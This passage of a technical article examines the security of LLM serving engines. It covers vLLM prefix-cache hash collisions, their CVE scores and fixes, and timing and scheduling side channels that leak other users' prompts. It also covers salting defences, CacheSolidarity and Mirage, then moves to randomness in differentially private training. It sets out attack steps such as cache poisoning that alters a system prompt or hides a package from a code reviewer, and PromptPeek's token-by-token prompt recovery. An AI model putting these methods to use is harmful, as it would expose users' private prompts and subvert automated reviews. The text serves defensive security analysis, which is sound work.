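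A cache also receives new prompts all the time. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), which reproduces vLLM's advisory, estimates one collision per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages with 300 tokens each. That cache holds about 940,000 blocks, and each new message adds about 19 labels, any of which could match a stored one. The chance of a collision per message is therefore 19 × 940,000 / 2⁶⁴, or about one in a trillion. At 1,000 requests per second, that is an average of one collision about every 32 years.

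In the discussion of russellb's fix, a user called nFunctor suspected that a collision had already happened. In a large batch of summaries, text from one had appeared in another. "London is the capital of" had become "London is my favourite", and both phrases occurred in the batch. russellb thought a collision was possible. Given the odds, an ordinary bug seems more likely, unless Python's hash function spreads real token data much less evenly than the estimate assumes. nFunctor was also running other optimisations at the time, including one in which the engine guesses several tokens ahead, and had not been able to reproduce the error.

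### Collisions on purpose

The birthday calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who deliberately constructs a collision. Wu, Ying and colleagues tested how hard that was in *Cache Me, Catch You*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They ran vLLM 0.6.4 under Python 3.12 on a machine with two processor cores, 128 GB of memory and a consumer graphics card. Because `hash()` is reversible, they could search far fewer than 2⁶⁴ combinations. They found a suitable collision in about 30 minutes, using computing time they priced at $0.05 to rent, and reached a cache-hit rate of 100%.

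The attacker sends a prompt with the same label as one they expect someone else to send. The engine stores the attacker's keys and values under that label. When the other prompt arrives, the engine finds the label in its table and uses the attacker's keys and values instead of processing the genuine text that the label stands for. The model still reads the end of the new prompt, so it doesn't simply repeat its answer to the attacker.

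In one test, the researchers replaced part of an assistant's system prompt with a false instruction. In another, a model reviewing code for security problems correctly warned about a suspicious software package. After the researchers prepared the cache, the model reviewed the same code and did not mention the package. They also found that a block could collide with an earlier block in the same prompt, so that the model never processed the later one. This matters for automated review when the person submitting the text wants the model to overlook something.

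The attack works only if the attacker shares a cache with the victim and knows how the victim's prompt begins, although some companies publish their system prompts. It fails if the genuine block is already in the cache, as it usually is on a busy server except just after the prompt has changed. The tested version also used vLLM's older engine, which left prefix caching off by default, so only operators who had turned it on were exposed. The researchers attacked only servers they had set up themselves and assumed that an attacker could send unlimited queries.

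### Why the official score was only 2.6

The advisory rates the vulnerability 2.6 out of 10, or "low". Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183* gives the same score and describes an attack that works over a network and needs few privileges, but has high complexity and requires another user to do something. Red Hat rates the damage to data integrity as low and reports no effect on confidentiality or availability. NVD had not published its own score.

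Some of this is compatible with the 30-minute search. In this scoring system, complexity covers conditions outside the attacker's control, and here the attacker needs a known prompt, a shared cache and the right moment, however fast the search is. In the attacks on other users, a victim also has to send the targeted prompt. But when an attacker submits a document with a self-colliding block to an automated reviewer, it is hard to see what further action a user would have to take.

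The larger disagreement is about how much damage a collision can do. The score rates a wrong answer from the model as a limited loss of integrity, which is reasonable for a chatbot whose user can ask again. Wu and colleagues consider systems that act on the answer, such as one that approves financial transactions, where a wrong answer does more harm. But a score for vLLM can't account for every product built on it. The rating of no effect on confidentiality is also questionable. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, the user who proposed SHA-256 was mainly concerned about leaked context, since the engine might continue one person's request from another's stored text.

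There is no sign that anyone exploited the flaw. The security company Miggo's page *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) records that it was not on the list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited and estimates the probability of exploitation at 0.05%. The low score is therefore defensible as a general guide to priority for administrators, but it was a poor guide for anyone who ran a shared server with caching turned on and let the model make decisions.

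### SHA-256 as an option, then as the default

The random starting value stopped attackers from preparing collisions in advance. To hit a cache of 50,000 messages by trial and error, an attacker would have to send about 2⁴⁰ messages, which Wu and colleagues estimate would cost $88 million. But this protection only worked if the starting value stayed secret, because the underlying function was still reversible.

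In March 2025, dr75 contributed SHA-256, the stronger hash function, to vLLM in *Support SHA256 as hash function in prefix caching* (2025). The proposal was originally called "Use SHA256 instead of hash()", but by the time the maintainers accepted it, SHA-256 had become an opt-in setting, available from version 0.8.3. An edition of vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* from that period advised operators with several tenants to turn it on.

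The first section gave some of the developers' timings for a prompt of 50,000 tokens, or 3,125 blocks. A fuller set, which includes a new run on the M2, also shows which steps take the extra time. `hash()` can work on Python's numbers directly, but SHA-256 needs them converted to bytes first, so the benchmark also timed `hash()` after the same conversion.

| Method | Apple M2 | Intel Xeon, 2.2 GHz |
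|---|---|---|
| `hash()` | 0.68 ms | 1.53 ms |
| Conversion to bytes, then `hash()` | 1.94 ms | 4.42 ms |
| Conversion to bytes, then SHA-256 | 3.58 ms | 7.78 ms |
| Extra time for SHA-256 over plain `hash()` | 2.90 ms | 6.25 ms |

SHA-256 took about five times as long as `hash()`, adding one to two microseconds per block. Almost half of the extra time went into the conversion. The conversion method could matter more than the choice of hash function. With JSON, a common text format, SHA-256 took 20.79 milliseconds on the Xeon. BLAKE3, which the reviewer had suggested, was slightly slower than SHA-256 on the M2 and slightly faster on the Xeon.

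For comparison, dr75 gave 1.6 seconds as the time to first token for a prompt of this length on an NVIDIA H100. The extra hashing would add 0.2% to that at the M2's speed and 0.4% at the Xeon's. The percentage is higher when more of the prompt is cached, because the engine still hashes the whole prompt while the GPU skips the cached part. If a cache hit cut the time to 0.1 seconds, the Xeon's extra 6.25 milliseconds would add about 6%.

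Hashing also doesn't hold up the GPU at every step, unlike the three-millisecond delay in the first section's example. The engine hashes a prompt once when it arrives, then hashes one block for every 16 tokens it generates. According to the forum thread, this adds about 0.1 milliseconds to a 1,000-token answer. As for russellb's concern about memory, a SHA-256 label takes 32 bytes instead of 8, which adds 24 MB per million blocks, not counting any overhead from Python.

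vLLM made SHA-256 the default in version 0.11. The current guide says that this "addresses collision risks", but there was also a practical argument for the change. PeaBrane, in *[Feature]: Use deterministic hashing for KV events always*, had asked for SHA-256 everywhere because NVIDIA's Dynamo, a framework that coordinates several engines, needs every engine to give the same block the same label. With `hash()` and a random start, that worked only if operators fixed Python's seed by hand. It is unclear whether the request influenced the decision.

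vLLM soon stopped offering the built-in function. Version 0.11.1 accepted only two variants of SHA-256, which differ in how they convert the data to bytes. In the documentation for version 0.12.0, *Automatic Prefix Caching* still described `hash()` as the default. An operator who relied on that description would have believed the server was less secure than it was.

### A faster option returns

vLLM's developers later added xxHash as an opt-in for operators who want faster hashing. The guide warns that a non-cryptographic function "theoretically increases the risk of hash collisions" and could "even leak private information in multi-tenant environments". Operators must install an extra package and select the function themselves.

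Accidental collisions are much less likely with this option than with the old default, because its labels have 128 bits. The birthday formula becomes n²/2¹²⁹, which is negligible for a million blocks. The warning matters for deliberate collisions. Wu and colleagues attacked 64-bit labels, so their 30-minute figure doesn't apply to a 128-bit function, but an operator has no assurance that xxHash would resist a determined attacker.

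Another change makes the choice of function more important. According to the release notes for *v0.29.0*, the first block's starting value is again the same on every server by default, so operators of distributed caches no longer have to set a fixed Python seed. This reverses the February 2025 fix. It should be harmless with SHA-256, since knowing the starting value doesn't help anyone find a collision. With xxHash, an attacker could again search for collisions before contacting the server, unless the operator adds a secret, such as the cache salts described in the next section.

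### Four rules, and an image with the wrong shape

A strong hash function is only one part of a safe cache. Wu and colleagues set out four rules:

1. If two inputs turn into the same bytes before hashing, they must mean the same thing.
2. Users or groups that should be kept apart must receive different labels, even for identical inputs.
3. Different bytes must receive different labels, except with negligible probability.
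4. The cache may return a stored result only for a match that satisfies the other rules.

vLLM's use of `hash()` broke the third rule. Its handling of images broke the first, even though it used BLAKE3. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46722* explains that versions from 0.7.0 until 0.9.0 hashed only an image's raw pixel data and left out its width, height and colour mode. An image of 30 × 100 pixels could therefore get the same label as one of 100 × 30, because both consist of the same 3,000 pixels in the same order. To a viewer, one may be a clear photograph and the other a jumble of stripes.

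The researchers demonstrated this with a model meant to keep dog pictures out of a cat lovers' club. They first submitted a reshaped, unrecognisable version of a dog photograph, and the model found no dog. When they then submitted the original, the engine treated it as the image it had already processed, so the photograph passed. Finding this collision took almost no computation. Images that store their colours in a separate palette had a similar problem, because the same pixel data can produce very different pictures with different palettes.

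Including the image's dimensions would have added only a few bytes to an input of thousands or millions, so the omission looks like a mistake rather than an attempt to save time. vLLM's fix converts every image to a standard colour format and includes its shape in the hash. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM adopted the same method.

Official descriptions of this flaw also differ on its severity. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025) lists a medium score of 4.2 from both GitHub and Red Hat, and shows that GitHub scored it as causing no loss of integrity. Yet Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* says that an attacker can use the flaw to poison the cache, which is a loss of integrity in the ordinary sense. Tenable's *CVE-2025-46722* rates the flaw "high".

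SGLang used SHA-256 for images held in ordinary memory but kept only 30 bits of the result, to fit the engine's token format. Labels that short make accidental collisions realistic. The birthday formula becomes n²/2³¹, which gives a collision probability of about one half for 33,000 images. SGLang later lengthened the labels to 64 bits, but the researchers still produced a collision by adjusting a few pixels. For images held in GPU memory, SGLang used a simplified xxHash. Speed may have been the reason for that choice, but the paper doesn't cite the developers on it.

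The fourth rule concerns semantic caches, which store complete answers and return them to anyone who asks a similar enough question. GPTCache, a widely used example, measures similarity with a separate model instead of a hash function. With its default threshold, it returned the team's planted answers for 66% of test questions on average. Tightening the threshold reduces the risk but also how often the cache saves work.

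### Costs of the defences

The random starting value needs no extra computation, but machines that share a cache must also share this secret value. Wu and colleagues report that SHA-256 takes ten times as long as the fast function, compared with five times in vLLM's own benchmark. They agree with vLLM that the effect on the whole request is small, citing its figure of 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token. They also suggest larger blocks, which need fewer labels. DeepSeek uses blocks of 64 tokens and OpenAI uses blocks of 1,024. With larger blocks, however, prompts must match over more tokens before the engine can reuse anything.

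Protecting semantic caches adds much more delay. When the team had a second language model check each match, the planted answers' average hit rate fell from 66% to 27%, but the check added 0.2 to 3 seconds before the first token, a long delay for a cache meant to avoid running a model.

### Which engines still use fast hashes

Wu and colleagues surveyed the functions that other engines use to label text. The table combines their findings with the developers' responses and later changes.

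| Engine | Function for text in the survey | Response or later change |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's `hash()` | random start in 0.7.2, SHA-256 by default from 0.11 |
| LMDeploy (Shanghai AI Lab) | Python's `hash()` | acknowledged the report |
| AIBrix (used by ByteDance) | xxHash | added a random starting value |
| rtp-llm (Alibaba) | Jenkins hash, a fast function | acknowledged the report |
| Text Generation Inference (Hugging Face) | xxHash | not among the projects the team reported to |
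| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | similar to FNV, a fast function | marked as not open to collisions |
| SGLang | none | acknowledged the report, which concerned images |

SGLang doesn't need hash labels for text because it stores prompts in a tree of token sequences and compares the tokens directly. Other engines prefer hashing because it makes the data structure simpler and lets several machines share stored blocks more easily. The paper does not explain why TensorRT-LLM's fast hash function is safe from collisions.

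AIBrix kept its fast hash function. VulDB's *Submit #509958*, a vulnerability report on version 0.2.0, had recommended a secret, unpredictable seed shared by all machines in a cluster. It advised against copying vLLM's fix, which used a random value that differed between processes and would have prevented AIBrix's machines from reusing each other's cached work.

LMDeploy and rtp-llm had confirmed the problem by the time of the paper, but the researchers listed neither among the projects that had fixed it. These two and Text Generation Inference are the engines most likely to still use an unprotected fast hash, though any of them may have changed since the survey. Outsiders don't know which hash functions closed services such as those of OpenAI and Google use.

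## What can users learn about each other's prompts when a server reuses cached work?

A strong hash function stops a serving engine from reusing the wrong work, but even correct reuse can reveal information about another customer's prompt. The first token of a response arrives sooner when the beginning of the prompt is cached, so a customer who shares the cache can test a guess at another's prompt by sending it and timing the response. Security engineers call this leak through response times a timing side channel. How much an attacker can learn this way depends largely on what they already know.

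### How large the time difference is

In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured how caching a prefix affects the time to first token on vLLM 0.26.0, using a 7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100. With a 2,119-token prefix, the time was 149.6 milliseconds when the engine processed the prefix from scratch and 32.8 milliseconds when it found the prefix in its cache. With a 1,447-token prefix, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. The effect also appeared under another engine, llama.cpp, where a smaller model on an Apple M4 chip took 1,861 milliseconds without the cache and 173 with it.

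Addagada used the server's own counters to check that almost none of the requests meant to be uncached had used the cache, and also took the vLLM times from the server. This makes the measurement clean, but an attacker has to time responses over a network, where delays vary.

The saving of 117 milliseconds is about 0.055 milliseconds per token. This per-token figure is close to the theoretical estimate of 0.045 milliseconds that *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives for a model of the same size on the same chip. Reusing a block of 16 tokens saves just under 0.9 milliseconds, so an attacker can easily recognise a long cached document but may struggle to tell whether one more block matches.

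*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) examines when the timing difference is large enough to exploit. The difference grew with the length of the prefix and the size of the model, and was smaller on an H100 than on the slower A100. It was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. It also disappeared when many requests arrived at once, because waiting in the queue then took longer than processing the prefix. A server may therefore leak information only when traffic is light, such as at night.

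### Four kinds of question

Addagada distinguishes attackers by what they want to find out, since the number of guesses they need varies enormously.

| Goal | Guesses needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct free text | about 10⁸³ per block | recover a letter that someone pasted into a chat |
| Identify one of several known prompts | up to one per candidate | find out which of 200 contracts a law firm uploaded |
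| Fill in a field of a known template | up to one per possible value | find an account number in a bank's standard query |
| Confirm a single value | one | find out whether anyone has just looked up account 12345678 |

vLLM reuses cached work only in complete blocks. An attacker who gets 15 of a block's 16 tokens right sees the same slow response as one who gets none right, so they have to guess all 16 together. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are 152,000¹⁶, or about 10⁸³, possible blocks. If vLLM matched single tokens, the attacker could find them one at a time, with at most 16 × 152,000, or about 2.4 million, guesses.

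This calculation treats every sequence of tokens as equally likely, but real text is fairly predictable. Song and colleagues tested the effect of larger units by changing the minimum number of tokens that an engine would share. When they raised it from one to four, the share of tokens their attack recovered fell from 91.5% to 49.0%, and queries per token rose from 215 to 471. Blocks of 16 would presumably stop most attempts to recover free text, although an attacker might still guess a standard opening.

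Large blocks give much less protection when the attacker knows the template, because the attacker then has to guess only the tokens that vary. Addagada's example is "Show transactions for account <n> in <month>". An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values, or between 10⁴ and 10⁶ if the attacker knows the digits that identify the bank's branch. If the month falls in the same block, the attacker has to guess it too, which multiplies the number of possibilities by 12.

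An attacker can confirm one value with a single guess. Repeating this for a list of known customers could reveal whose accounts the bank's staff had looked up, and roughly when, without recovering any text that anyone typed.

The figure of one request holds only if a single timing gives a clear answer. On Addagada's server, one matching block would save less than a millisecond, which network delays could easily hide. The attacker can't simply repeat the measurement, because the first attempt caches their own prompt and so makes the second one fast regardless. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* when they tried and failed to recover prompts token by token.

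A known template can also make the signal stronger. Because the labels are chained, the blocks after the account number all match only if the guessed number is right. If 1,000 tokens of fixed instructions follow the account number, the difference on Addagada's server would grow to about 55 milliseconds.

How often such situations arise depends on the application. In ordinary chats, most reuse comes from a user's own earlier messages, and two strangers rarely begin with the same long text. Addagada considers forms and templates the most dangerous case for customer data, and also warns about code assistants, where the shared beginning may be a company's confidential code. Pennas and colleagues ran an automatic detector for personal information on four public collections of prompts. It flagged 19% to 27% of prompts in the three collections of conversations and 76% in the fourth, which contained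 written instructions. The share of prompts containing secrets is probably lower, since the detector also flags names and places in questions about public figures.

### Attacks on test servers

PromptPeek, the attack with the highest reported success rates, doesn't measure time at all. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, designed it for SGLang, which can match prompts one token at a time. It exploits a scheduling rule called longest prefix match, under which SGLang serves the waiting request with the most cached tokens first. Suppose that a victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and that the attacker has already recovered the first three words:

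1. The attacker asks a language model on their own computer for likely next words, such as "a", "an" and "the".
2. They send a batch of identical dummy requests with an implausible ending, "Imagine you are %", to keep the server busy. The candidates follow, and then another batch of dummies.
3. The server processes the first few dummies and caches them. Every waiting dummy now matches four cached tokens. The candidate ending in "an" also matches four, because of the victim's prompt, but the other candidates match only three.
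4. The server answers the correct candidate between the two batches of dummies and leaves the wrong ones until last. The attacker reads the next word from this order and starts again.

The team tested the attack with Llama2-13B on one A100. Counting partial recoveries, it succeeded for 99% of prompts when the attacker knew the template and wanted the user's input, 98% when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template, and 95% when the attacker knew neither. In the hardest test, on 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace, the attack recovered 56 prompts completely and 102 in part. In one case, an attacker who knew a fitness template needed 60 requests, not counting dummy requests, to learn the user's gender, age, weight and height.

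For these measurements, the researchers simulated only one victim at a time. In a separate test, the attack recovered nearly whole prompts when up to about 200 users shared the server. With more users, other people's requests increasingly pushed the victim's prompt out of the cache before the attacker had finished.

EarlyBird, the attack by Song and colleagues, uses the time to first token. The researchers attacked a chatbot running on SGLang 0.3.0 over a local network and tried to recover its secret system prompt. An attacker can repeat measurements of a system prompt by clearing the cache with unrelated requests, then asking the chatbot any question to make the server process the prompt again. With SGLang's default settings, 15 unrelated requests were enough to clear the cache.

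With one measurement per token, the researchers recognised 88% of cached tokens and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. With ten, they recognised 99% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. In the full attack, they used a language model trained on similar system prompts to guess the next token, and reported a recovery rate of 89.0% at an average of 111 queries per recovered token. The recovered passages were mostly short, because the attack can't continue past a token that it fails to guess. Of 200 system prompts, the best 100 results averaged 11.6 recovered tokens, and the longest recovered passage had 81.

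*InputSnatch* (2024), by Zheng, Han and colleagues, covers engines that match whole blocks, including vLLM. The attacker knows the template and fills in its fields one at a time. According to Addagada's summary, this recovered disease names in 62% of cases but symptom descriptions in only 13.5%, under realistic limits on time and request rate. The difference fits the table above, since there are far fewer disease names than ways to describe symptoms. The researchers also attacked semantic caches and extracted 43% to 100% of the content across thirteen areas of law.

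These success rates are not comparable. PromptPeek's 95% to 99% refers to prompts recovered at least in part, EarlyBird's 89% refers to individual tokens, and InputSnatch's 62% refers to the values of one field in a known template. The attackers also had different prior knowledge and targeted different engines.

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) compared EarlyBird and InputSnatch more fairly by running versions of both on the same servers. EarlyBird had to find one hidden token among 467 candidates, and InputSnatch had to find a name and a medical condition, each from a list of 500. On a model with 14 billion parameters, EarlyBird succeeded in 92.4% of cases and InputSnatch in 59.4%. The rates were 33.4% and 34.2%, respectively, on a model with 8 billion parameters, and 6.2% and zero on one with 1.8 billion. How severe an attack appears therefore depends heavily on the model, mainly because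 larger models take longer to process uncached text.

In Addagada's simulation, the PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch attacks all had success rates of 100% against unprotected servers. Every cache hit took 5 milliseconds and every miss took 50, and Addagada acknowledges that the 100% follows from this design. Addagada also models PromptPeek as a timing attack, although the original attack relies on the order of responses.

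### Commercial services

Gu and colleagues tested whether real services shared caches between customers. In September and October 2024, they tested 17 providers with prompts made of 5,000 random letters, so that nobody else could have sent the same text. One account sent a prompt, then another account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new ones, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Each test cost at most $8.44.

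The researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared the cache for at least one model among all customers. OpenAI shared its chat model's cache only within an organisation, as its documentation said, but shared the cache for its embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search, among all customers. Anthropic also limited sharing to the organisation. The test could miss some caches. DeepSeek reported in its responses how many tokens came from the cache, yet the researchers found no difference in its response times.

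After the team reported its results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending global sharing or updating their documentation. According to Pennas and colleagues, by 2026 OpenAI still shared caches within an organisation and warned customers about timing, while Anthropic had narrowed sharing from the organisation to the workspace. Azure OpenAI separated caches by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. The survey does not cover the smaller hosting companies in the 2024 audit, so it is unclear how many still share caches globally.

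Separate caches for each account don't protect users from each other when an application sends everyone's requests through one account. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with a document summariser they had built on DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek isolates its customers from each other, but the summariser's users shared one customer account. The attacker had a list of 200 documents and tried to find which ones another user had uploaded. The attack treated any response that began within two seconds as a cache hit, and it recognised 89% of the uploaded documents while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The documents contained about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, which may explain why the researchers could see a timing difference that Gu and colleagues had not found with 5,000 tokens.

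Companies that resell access to several models can create the same problem. According to Promptfoo, which maintains a database of AI vulnerabilities, the study *KeyPooling* observed reuse of cached work between customers in five gateway configurations. The researchers deliberately set up these gateways to pool customers, so the study shows that the leak is possible but not how common it is.

### What a salt protects and what it costs

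vLLM's own defence is the opt-in `cache_salt` mentioned in the first section. vLLM mixes it into the label of a prompt's first block, and so into all the later labels. People who trust each other can use the same salt and continue to share. The salt has to be secret, or the operator has to assign it, because an attacker who knows a victim's salt could attach it to their own requests. vLLM introduced the option after the disclosure of the timing leak, which has the catalogue number CVE-2025-46570.

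Operators can get a similar effect by changing the layout of their prompts. Addagada calculates that two prompts with a 2,119-token preamble can share 124 cached blocks if they first differ at token 1,990, but none if they first differ at token 5. An application that starts each prompt with a customer number therefore prevents customers from reusing each other's cached blocks, even without a salt, as long as customers can't choose the number themselves.

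vLLM's guide to prefix caching says that salting offers protection "without compromising performance", which is at odds with the warning in the project's own security guide. The calculation itself costs almost nothing: Addagada measured 1.3 microseconds of extra time per request for deriving a separate salt for each customer. The real cost is the lost sharing. If a company puts the same long system prompt before every customer's question, the engine has to process that prompt again for each salt and store a separate copy of the results.

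Those copies can fill a GPU's memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues put the storage at roughly one megabyte per token, so a 2,000-token system prompt would take up about 2 GB for each customer. Many newer models need much less, but every copy still leaves less room for other cached prompts, so the engine has to discard them sooner.

Yan and Zhang measured the effect in SGLang with 500 simulated users who sent ordinary public prompts. On the 14-billion-parameter model, at one request per second, using either separate caches for each tenant or salts raised the median time to first token by 44% to 46%. On the smallest model, delays increased several-fold under heavier load. In a throughput test on the 8-billion-parameter model, a server with separate caches handled at most about 14 requests per second. When 24 requests arrived per second, a server with a shared cache completed about 1.6 times as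 many as one with separate caches.

The experiment used a different salt for each request, so even a user's own follow-up question could not reuse earlier work. An operator would normally give each customer a single salt. Changing the salt with every request doesn't fully account for the slowdown, because separate caches for each tenant were about as slow. But the traffic was spread over 500 users, so each probably had little earlier work of their own to reuse.

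The performance loss from isolation can be much smaller with other traffic. When Pennas and colleagues simulated users who repeated their own prompts and shared nothing with others, isolation performed about as well as unrestricted caching. When all the repetition was between users, isolation left the cache with nothing to reuse. Gu and colleagues expected isolation to preserve much of the benefit of caching, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. However, a study that Pennas and colleagues cite found that up to 30% of requests in real collections reused the beginning of another user's request.

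vLLM's statement is therefore correct about the extra computation, and roughly correct for customers whose prompts have little in common. As a general promise it is wrong. The 45% is not a measurement of vLLM, and the exact figure will vary, but a service that gives thousands of customers the same long system prompt should expect a noticeable slowdown.

### Keeping some of the sharing

Addagada proposes adding the salt later, at the first block where customers' prompts diverge. Customers would share the cached system prompt, and the salt would separate only what follows. For a 2,000-token system prompt and 119 private tokens, Addagada estimates a time to first token of 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 32.8 if the engine reuses everything and 149.6 if it reuses nothing. The proposal would therefore preserve 93% of the benefit of caching, or 63% with a 1,500-token system prompt.

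These numbers are extrapolated from the A100 timings, and nobody has measured a working version. vLLM would need a new parameter for the salt's position, and the operator would have to know where the private text begins. The method would protect customers from each other, but it leaves the shared part open to guessing, so it would not protect a company's secret system prompt, which was EarlyBird's target.

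CacheSolidarity, the system by Pennas and colleagues, finds where shared text ends by tracking which users create and reuse each cached block. Suppose two patients send the same clinic's template with different names. When the second request arrives, the system marks the last block they share. A third user can still reuse the template, but not the first patient's name or anything after it. The system can also switch this protection off when cache hits and misses take about the same time, because an attacker would then learn nothing from the timing.

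The researchers built CacheSolidarity into vLLM 0.8.5 and measured it on real hardware. Averaged over their simulated workloads, it performed within 5% to 10% of unrestricted sharing, and its time to first token was up to 30% lower than with full isolation. It left about 4% of the prompts in their four collections unprotected. Some had a secret in the first block, where there is no earlier block to mark. In the others, the attacker was the first to reuse someone else's prompt and guessed the secret on the first attempt.

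The second gap matters most when an attacker wants to confirm a single value, because that takes only one attempt. It closes once two other customers have used the template, so it mainly affects new or rarely used templates.

SafeKV, an earlier system that the team rebuilt for comparison, uses rules and language models to decide which prompts are sensitive and isolates only those. It protected about 97% of prompts but missed indirect clues such as "I work in the only bakery in the city". Running the extra language model on the same GPU also slowed the server.

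Mirage, by Yan and Zhang, leaves the cache shared but delays the output. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive beginning. The first gets a normal response. From the second onwards, Mirage holds back the answer until almost any uncached request would have started producing text, and delays the remaining tokens by the same amount. An attacker then sees a slow response whether the guess was right or wrong. The delay uses no computing capacity, because the GPU finishes the work at its usual speed and can move on to other requests.

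In tests on SGLang, Mirage reduced the EarlyBird attack's success rate on the 14-billion-parameter model from 92.4% to 0.2%, and the InputSnatch attack's from 59.4% to 0.4%. Ordinary public prompts took at most 1.5% longer. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a legitimate first request for a sensitive text took 150 milliseconds, while requests during an attack took 418 milliseconds.

If the timing is clear, the free first attempt is again enough to confirm a single value, such as whether someone has just looked up a particular account. Yan and Zhang are right that one attempt cannot reveal a long, unpredictable secret. Operators can remove the free attempt, and every request for a sensitive text then takes about 417 milliseconds. Mirage also counts attempts separately for each logged-in user, so an attacker with several accounts would presumably get one free attempt with each.

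For services that can't tolerate any leak between customers, Pennas and colleagues recommend full isolation, despite its cost.

### Defaults in vLLM and SGLang

Current versions of vLLM turn prefix caching on and leave isolation off by default, so an operator's customers share a cache unless the operator changes these settings.

The evidence for SGLang is older. Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote that automatic sharing was enabled and that longest prefix match was the default scheduling rule, and EarlyBird worked against version 0.3.0 without any special settings for clearing the cache. Yan and Zhang's experiments show that SGLang still supported sharing between tenants in 2026, but not which settings a new installation starts with.

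vLLM's developers cited performance for turning caching on, but not for leaving isolation off, and there is another plausible reason for that. As Addagada points out, the serving engine doesn't know which customer sent a request, because the application in front of it handles logins. vLLM therefore can't give each customer a salt on its own. Without that information, it could only share work among everyone or isolate every single request, which would remove nearly all the benefit of prefix caching.

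## Are fast random number generators safe for privacy and robustness guarantees?

Some developers add random noise during training to protect the people whose data trained the model. Most machine-learning libraries take the random numbers for this noise from fast generators that were not designed to withstand an attacker. These generators are harmless in ordinary training, but if an outsider can work out which numbers the software used, they can subtract the noise and undermine the privacy guarantee.

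### Seeds and generators

Software usually gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), an algorithm that expands a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so anyone who knows the algorithm and the seed can reproduce every number.

Three fast pseudorandom number generators are common in machine learning. On CPUs, PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister, which keeps 624 numbers in memory and repeatedly scrambles them. Someone who sees 624 complete outputs in a row can reconstruct those numbers and predict every later output. On GPUs, PyTorch uses Philox, which is also TensorFlow's default, while Google's JAX library uses ThreeFry. Philox and ThreeFry pass each value of a counter (1, 2, 3 and so on) through a simplified cipher. No output depends on the one before it, so thousands of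 GPU cores can generate numbers at the same time. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) reports that Philox's designers deliberately weakened the cipher to make it faster.

A cryptographically secure generator (CSPRNG) must meet a stricter standard than a fast one. No feasible computation can distinguish its output from true randomness, so nobody can predict the next number from the earlier ones. Its seed must also be secret and come from a range too large to search. Otherwise, an attacker can guess the seed by trying every possibility, however strong the algorithm is. Linux provides random bytes for seeding through `/dev/urandom`, which derives them from unpredictable events such as the timing of keystrokes.

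Ordinary training uses random numbers to split and shuffle the data, set the model's starting weights and temporarily switch off parts of the network. These numbers need the right statistical distribution, but they don't need to be secret, and researchers often publish their seeds so that others can repeat an experiment. An attacker who can choose the numbers is more dangerous than one who only knows them. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) describes attacks such as putting the training examples in a harmful order, but these generally require some control over the software.

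### How noise protects training data

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*, give the standard definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set Y of possible outputs,

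Pr[M(X) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ Y] + δ

With ε = 1.1, e^ε is about 3, so including someone's record can at most triple the probability of any outcome, plus a small allowance δ. The maintainers of Opacus suggest a δ smaller than one divided by the number of training examples.

The usual way to train such a model is called DP-SGD. Each step works as follows:

1. The software selects each of the n training examples with probability q.
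2. For each selected example, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on that example.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit S, so that no example can have an outsized effect.
4. It adds the gradients together, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zS, where the developer chooses z.
5. It divides the result by qn, the expected number of selected examples, and uses it to update the model.

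If G is the sum of the shortened gradients and N is the noise, the update is

u = (G + N) / qn

An attacker who sees u and can reproduce N can recover G exactly by computing qn·u − N. Differential privacy is supposed to hold even against someone who knows every record but one. That attacker could subtract everyone else's gradients from G, leaving one person's gradient. Prabhu and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed training data from gradients.

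The choice of examples has to be unpredictable too. According to McMahan and colleagues, a step with z of about 4.8 gives ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for the examples it uses. If each example has a 1% chance of selection, and the attacker doesn't know which ones the software selected, ε for the whole dataset falls to 0.01. Training with predictable selection is still differentially private, but the developer can no longer claim the lower ε, according to a reply in *Cryptographically Secure RNG in Opacus*, a thread on PyTorch's forum.

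McMahan and colleagues therefore require a CSPRNG for both the noise and the selection. Even that satisfies only computational differential privacy, a weaker definition, because the original allows for an attacker with unlimited computing power. They consider the difference unimportant in practice. They noted in 2018 that secure generators could already produce gigabytes of random numbers per second on a CPU.

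### Opacus and its outdated package

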